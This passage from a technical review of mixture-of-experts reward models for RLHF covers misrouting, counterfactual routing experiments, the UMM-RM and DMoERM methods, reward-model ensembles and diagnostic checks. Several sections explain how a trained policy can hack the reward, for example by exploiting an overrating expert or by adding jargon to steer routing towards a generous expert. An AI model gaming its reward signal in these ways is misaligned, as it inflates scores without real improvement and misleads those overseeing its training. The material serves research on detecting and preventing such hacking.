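| Average preference loss | 0.491 | 0.545 |
| Sparsity term (coefficient 0.5, five experts) | 0.190 | 0 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.545 |

The preference loss alone favours weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With the sparsity term, training favours giving all the weight to A, although B is better on 40% of the questions. The balance term wouldn't prevent this if B got enough weight on other prompts.

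### How much misrouting explains

Misrouting can't fully explain the lost accuracy. On academic questions the mixture scored slightly higher than its best expert, so giving all the weight to the fiction expert would have lowered its score. On cooking questions the router favoured the most accurate expert, yet the mixture got 5 fewer questions right than that expert alone.

The figures are also uncertain. The fiction expert's lead over academic expert A is 23 questions out of 617, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The size of the academic loss is doubtful too, because the single head's category figures don't match its overall accuracy.

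A better router might pick a different expert for each question, but it's hard to say how much accuracy this could add. If the five experts made independent mistakes, a router that picked a correct expert whenever there was one would score 99% on academic questions. The same router would score 97% with five experts that guessed at random, so this limit means very little. A more useful limit would count only what a router can predict from the prompt. A developer could estimate it by freezing the experts and training a new router on more data, without the sparsity term. If accuracy stayed well below the single head's, the experts would be the more likely problem.

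### Counterfactual routes in language models

Language models allow a more direct test of misrouting, because researchers can rerun a model on the same text with different experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four mixture-of-experts models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They took correct solutions that each model had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts in one layer, each the same size as the original set and drawn at random, with a weighting towards experts that the router rated highly. They then compared how probable each set made the actual next token.

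The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It groups tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets.

| | Above 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice is the best of the 33 sets | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

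Yoon and colleagues call the tokens in the last column fragile. On these tokens, the router chose the best set less often than a random pick would (3%), and the best set raised the probability by 20.4 points. In the other three models, the increase on fragile tokens was between 11.8 and 24.9 points.

These gaps overstate what a better router could gain, because the researchers identified the best set after seeing the answer. If the alternatives were no better on average than the router's choice, and their probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would still be about 20 points higher by luck. The average alternative is a more informative comparison, and the router's choice was only about as good. On uncertain tokens, the router's ranking of its highly rated experts seems to have been of little use.

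Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to how top-k routing learns. If C is the model's prediction loss on a token, the gradient on the logit of expert j is

∂C/∂s_j = g_j ∇C · ( E_j(x) − h ) if expert j ran, and 0 if it did not

where g_j is the expert's weight, E_j(x) is its output, h is the layer's output and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training therefore never learns whether an expert that didn't run would have done better. Load balancing doesn't supply this information, because its gradient depends on the experts' loads and the router's probabilities, not on what the experts output. It can bring a neglected expert back into use, but it can't indicate which tokens would suit that expert.

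Mixtures of linear heads compute every expert, so the mixture loss compares them on every label. When routing is very confident, though, they have nearly the same blind spot. An expert with a weight of 0.001 that gave the annotator's choice three times the mixture's probability would receive a gradient of only 0.002 on its routing logit.

To test whether the frozen experts could do better with different routing, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They used about 2,000 correct solutions to train the router to prefer better sets of experts found by sampling. The two models they tried this on then solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt counts tested.

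It's less clear that the update fixed the routing of fragile tokens. On the original solutions, the new router's choice was the best set for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the correct continuation on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. (The group of fragile tokens changed slightly between the two measurements.)

Researchers could run a similar test on a reward model with a mixture-of-experts backbone. They would swap the experts at one layer and check whether the score of the response people preferred rose or fell relative to the other response. It would make sense to test pairs with close scores, since a small change can reverse their ranking.

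### How a policy could exploit an expert

Routing errors matter more once a policy trains on the reward model's scores. No published experiment seems to isolate how routing affects reward hacking, so most of the argument has to be inferred from how the models are built.

If the router reads only the prompt, the policy can gain only from the experts' own errors. How much an error matters depends on the expert's weight. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* uses a standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty for drifting:

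p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but one expert overrates one of them by e. If that expert has routing weight π, the trained policy produces the overrated response exp(πe/β) times as often as the other. Here are the results for e = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Routing weight of the mistaken expert | How many times as common the overrated response becomes |
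|---|---|
| 0.2 (uniform routing, five experts) | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.877 (cooking expert in the garlic example) | 80 |
| 1 | 148 |

Uniform routing dilutes one expert's mistake, but a router that confidently selects that expert passes the mistake on almost unchanged. The paper proves more generally that the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. Actual training may not cause this much harm, since PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the best possible policy in the paper's experiments, although best-of-n came close to it.

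Confident routing can still be the safer choice if the favoured expert makes much smaller errors than the rest. Suppose K experts estimate the same true quality with independent errors, which have variance v for the favoured expert and 1 for each of the others. Using the favoured expert alone gives an error variance of v, while averaging all K experts equally gives (v + K − 1)/K². The favoured expert alone is better only when v is below 1/(K + 1), which is one-sixth for five experts.

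The Reddit mixture probably doesn't meet that condition. Its experts got about 67.5% of the questions in their own categories right, and the other experts got about 60% of those questions right. If quality and errors are normally distributed and the votes reflect true quality, v is about 0.3. An equal average would then have smaller errors than the specialist. On preference-700K the specialists have a larger lead, but a mixture of 20 experts also has a stricter threshold, 1/21.

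If the response affects the routing as well, the policy has another way to raise its score. It can write in a style that shifts weight towards a more generous expert. Experts can differ in generosity for no good reason, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt. With prompt-only routing, these constants cancel when the mixture compares two responses. With response-dependent routing, if expert k's scores include a constant C_k, the difference between responses y and y′ includes

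Σ [ π_k(x, y) − π_k(x, y′) ] C_k

If a cooking expert's scores centre on 0 and an academic expert's on 5, a response with enough jargon to move 0.1 of the weight to the academic expert gains about 0.5 points without being any better.

*Helping or Herding?* addresses a related problem in ensembles, where taking the lowest score makes no sense if the members add different constants to their scores. It adds η( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )² to the loss, with a small η, to pull each pair's average score towards zero. The same term could help a mixture. Training the experts and router together on the mixed score should also discourage arbitrary constants, but only to the extent that they cause errors on the training pairs, and a policy may write responses unlike any in those pairs.

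With prompt-only routing, the policy's strange responses also can't cause misrouting, but the router's mistakes are very consistent. If it sends casually worded legal questions to an expert that rewards sympathy over accuracy, the policy will get the same bad signal every time and learn from it.

### UMM-RM: training a mixture and merging it

Fu and Xue, whose routers process the response as well as the prompt, come closest to a direct test. They were concerned that a router might repeatedly send certain inputs to an expert that relied on length or stock phrases, and that the policy could exploit this. Their method, UMM-RM, trains a mixture and then merges the experts into an ordinary network with no router. They compared policies trained against the merged and unmerged versions.

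In each converted layer, the output for a token with representation u is

h = α FFN₀(u) + (1 − α) Σ π_e FFN_e(u)

FFN₀ is the expert that is always on, and α is its fixed weight, normally 0.75. The sum covers the m experts that the router selects from the other seven, with m set to 2, 4 or 6. All eight start as copies of the same block and the weights add up to 1, so the mixture initially gives the same output as the original network. Fu and Xue train it on preference pairs and then average the experts' parameters Θ:

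Θ_merged = α Θ₀ + (1 − α) Σ softmax(v)_e Θ_e

Here v has one number for each of the seven routed experts, all starting at zero, and training adjusts them for up to 200 steps on 1,000 preference pairs. The learning rate is so low (0.0001) that each number could probably move by only about 0.02, assuming the same Adam optimiser as in the rest of the training. The merged model is therefore close to an equal average of the routed experts, combined with the shared expert at a large fixed weight.

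Averaging experts' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, wx) and x = 1, an expert with w = 1 outputs 1 and an expert with w = −1 outputs 0. Their average output is 0.5, but the merged unit has w = 0 and outputs 0. Fu and Xue accordingly describe merging as an approximation inspired by ensembles.

The UMM-RM experiments used reward models built from four base models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed, while the reward model's own score kept trending upwards. With UMM-RM, the gold score peaked higher and then declined, but finished well above the ordinary model's.

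The comparison with unmerged mixtures, also on TinyLlama, had mixed results. With four active experts, the merged model reached higher gold scores sooner and then stayed fairly stable. With six, its gold score peaked higher but then fell, while the unmerged mixture's generally rose throughout training. Merging therefore isn't a reliable improvement, and keeping the router didn't always lead to hacking.

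Accuracy predicted these outcomes poorly. The merged model with six active experts was more accurate than its unmerged counterpart on all three preference tests, but its gold score fell and the counterpart's did not. An unmerged mixture with two active experts had the highest accuracy on the harmlessness test, at 59.8%.

When the shared expert's weight, α, was 0.1, the merged model's own score rose late in training while the gold score fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. The final gold score was highest with α = 0.5 and lowest with α = 0.9. These merged models have no router to exploit, so the hacking at α = 0.1 must come from what the experts learned.

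All of this evidence comes from small, weak reward models. The ordinary models based on TinyLlama and Pythia ranked the more helpful response higher only 44.6% of the time, and the one based on Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the more harmless response higher only 38.6% of the time, both worse than guessing. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it may have missed errors that they shared. Fu and Xue also don't measure how different the routed experts became, so specialisation may have had little to do with the gains.

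The final policies were not far apart either. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy trained with the six-expert UMM-RM.

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with an ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained with a mean ensemble | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |

The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. The clearest benefit of merging is speed. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary one, while the unmerged mixture takes 2.4 times as long and an ensemble of four takes 4.0 times.

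### DMoERM and ensembles under optimisation

Quan reports a more favourable result for DMoERM. Quan used the roleplay model to select the best of up to 60,000 responses from a policy with 1.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model, fine-tuned on the same task's data, provided the gold scores. Beyond about 8,000 responses, the ensembles overoptimised to varying degrees, but DMoERM's gold score stayed stable. DMoERM also outperformed the ensembles under PPO. Annotators increasingly preferred its responses to the ensembles' as optimisation continued, and its win rate reached about 87% with best-of-n and 68% with PPO.

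Misrouting could not have affected this test, so the result is not evidence about routers. Quan restricted the test to one task, which bypassed the classifier that chooses the task model, and every adapter within the roleplay model runs on every input. DMoERM also had ERNIE Bot's labels, which the ensembles lacked, and its higher accuracy may be enough to explain why it held up longer. The result is still encouraging for combining several trained judgements.

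There is more evidence on ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

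To see why the rule for combining scores matters, suppose a response deserves a score of 1, and four of five models give it 1 but the fifth gives it 11.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3 |
| Worst case | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −5 |
| Mixture with 0.9 on the mistaken model and 0.1 on another | 10 |
| Mixture with 0.1 on the mistaken model and 0.9 on another | 2 |

A mixture can do slightly better or much worse than the mean, depending on how the router weights its experts. It has no general protection against a single expert that is badly wrong.

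PPO was a harder test for the ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, but needed a small drift penalty (β = 0.01) to stop it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy.

No combining rule helps when every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake. For each task and model size, *Helping or Herding?* trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. They had similar accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the responses that the others ranked highest.

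Even with the most robust ensembles, which combined different pretraining runs, summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

Evidence conflicts on how well linear heads that share a backbone protect against reward hacking. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three linear heads on one backbone reached gold scores similar to those of three full models under PPO. Fu and Xue cite another comparison, in which ensembles of adapters resisted hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Neither comparison involves a router that gives most of the weight to one head.

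### Checks before and during policy training

No single measure detects all of these failures. A developer can start with the cheapest checks and leave policy training until last.

1. **Local and global entropy.** These need only prompts and can reveal collapse or uniform routing, but not misrouting or duplicate experts. To find duplicates, the developer should also check the correlation between the experts' score differences.
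2. **Accuracy by expert and category.** A table of each expert's accuracy beside its routing weight can reveal misrouting. It should include the full mixture and a single head on the same backbone, since the best expert may still be worse than either. The test set has to be large. Confirming a gap like the one between the fiction expert and academic expert A, at two standard errors, would take about 1,250 academic questions, twice as many as the Reddit test set has.
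3. **Expert removal.** Besides counting how many rankings change without an expert, a developer with preference labels can see whether the changes are improvements. If removing the expert with the most weight in a category makes the mixture more accurate there, the router is relying on it too much.
4. **Gold-score curves.** These plot the reward model's score and the gold score against the policy's drift from its starting point. The gold model should have different pretraining and different preference data, to reduce the chance that it shares the same errors. Separate curves for the prompts that each expert dominates would help too. If one of 20 experts dominates 5% of prompts and the gold score falls by 2 points on those alone, the overall average falls by only 0.1.

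If the routing depends on the response, the developer should also track the routing weights during policy training. If each expert produces its own score, the developer can rescore the trained policy's responses using the routing weights from the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. If much of the reward gain disappears and the gold score hasn't risen, the policy has probably learned to exploit the router.
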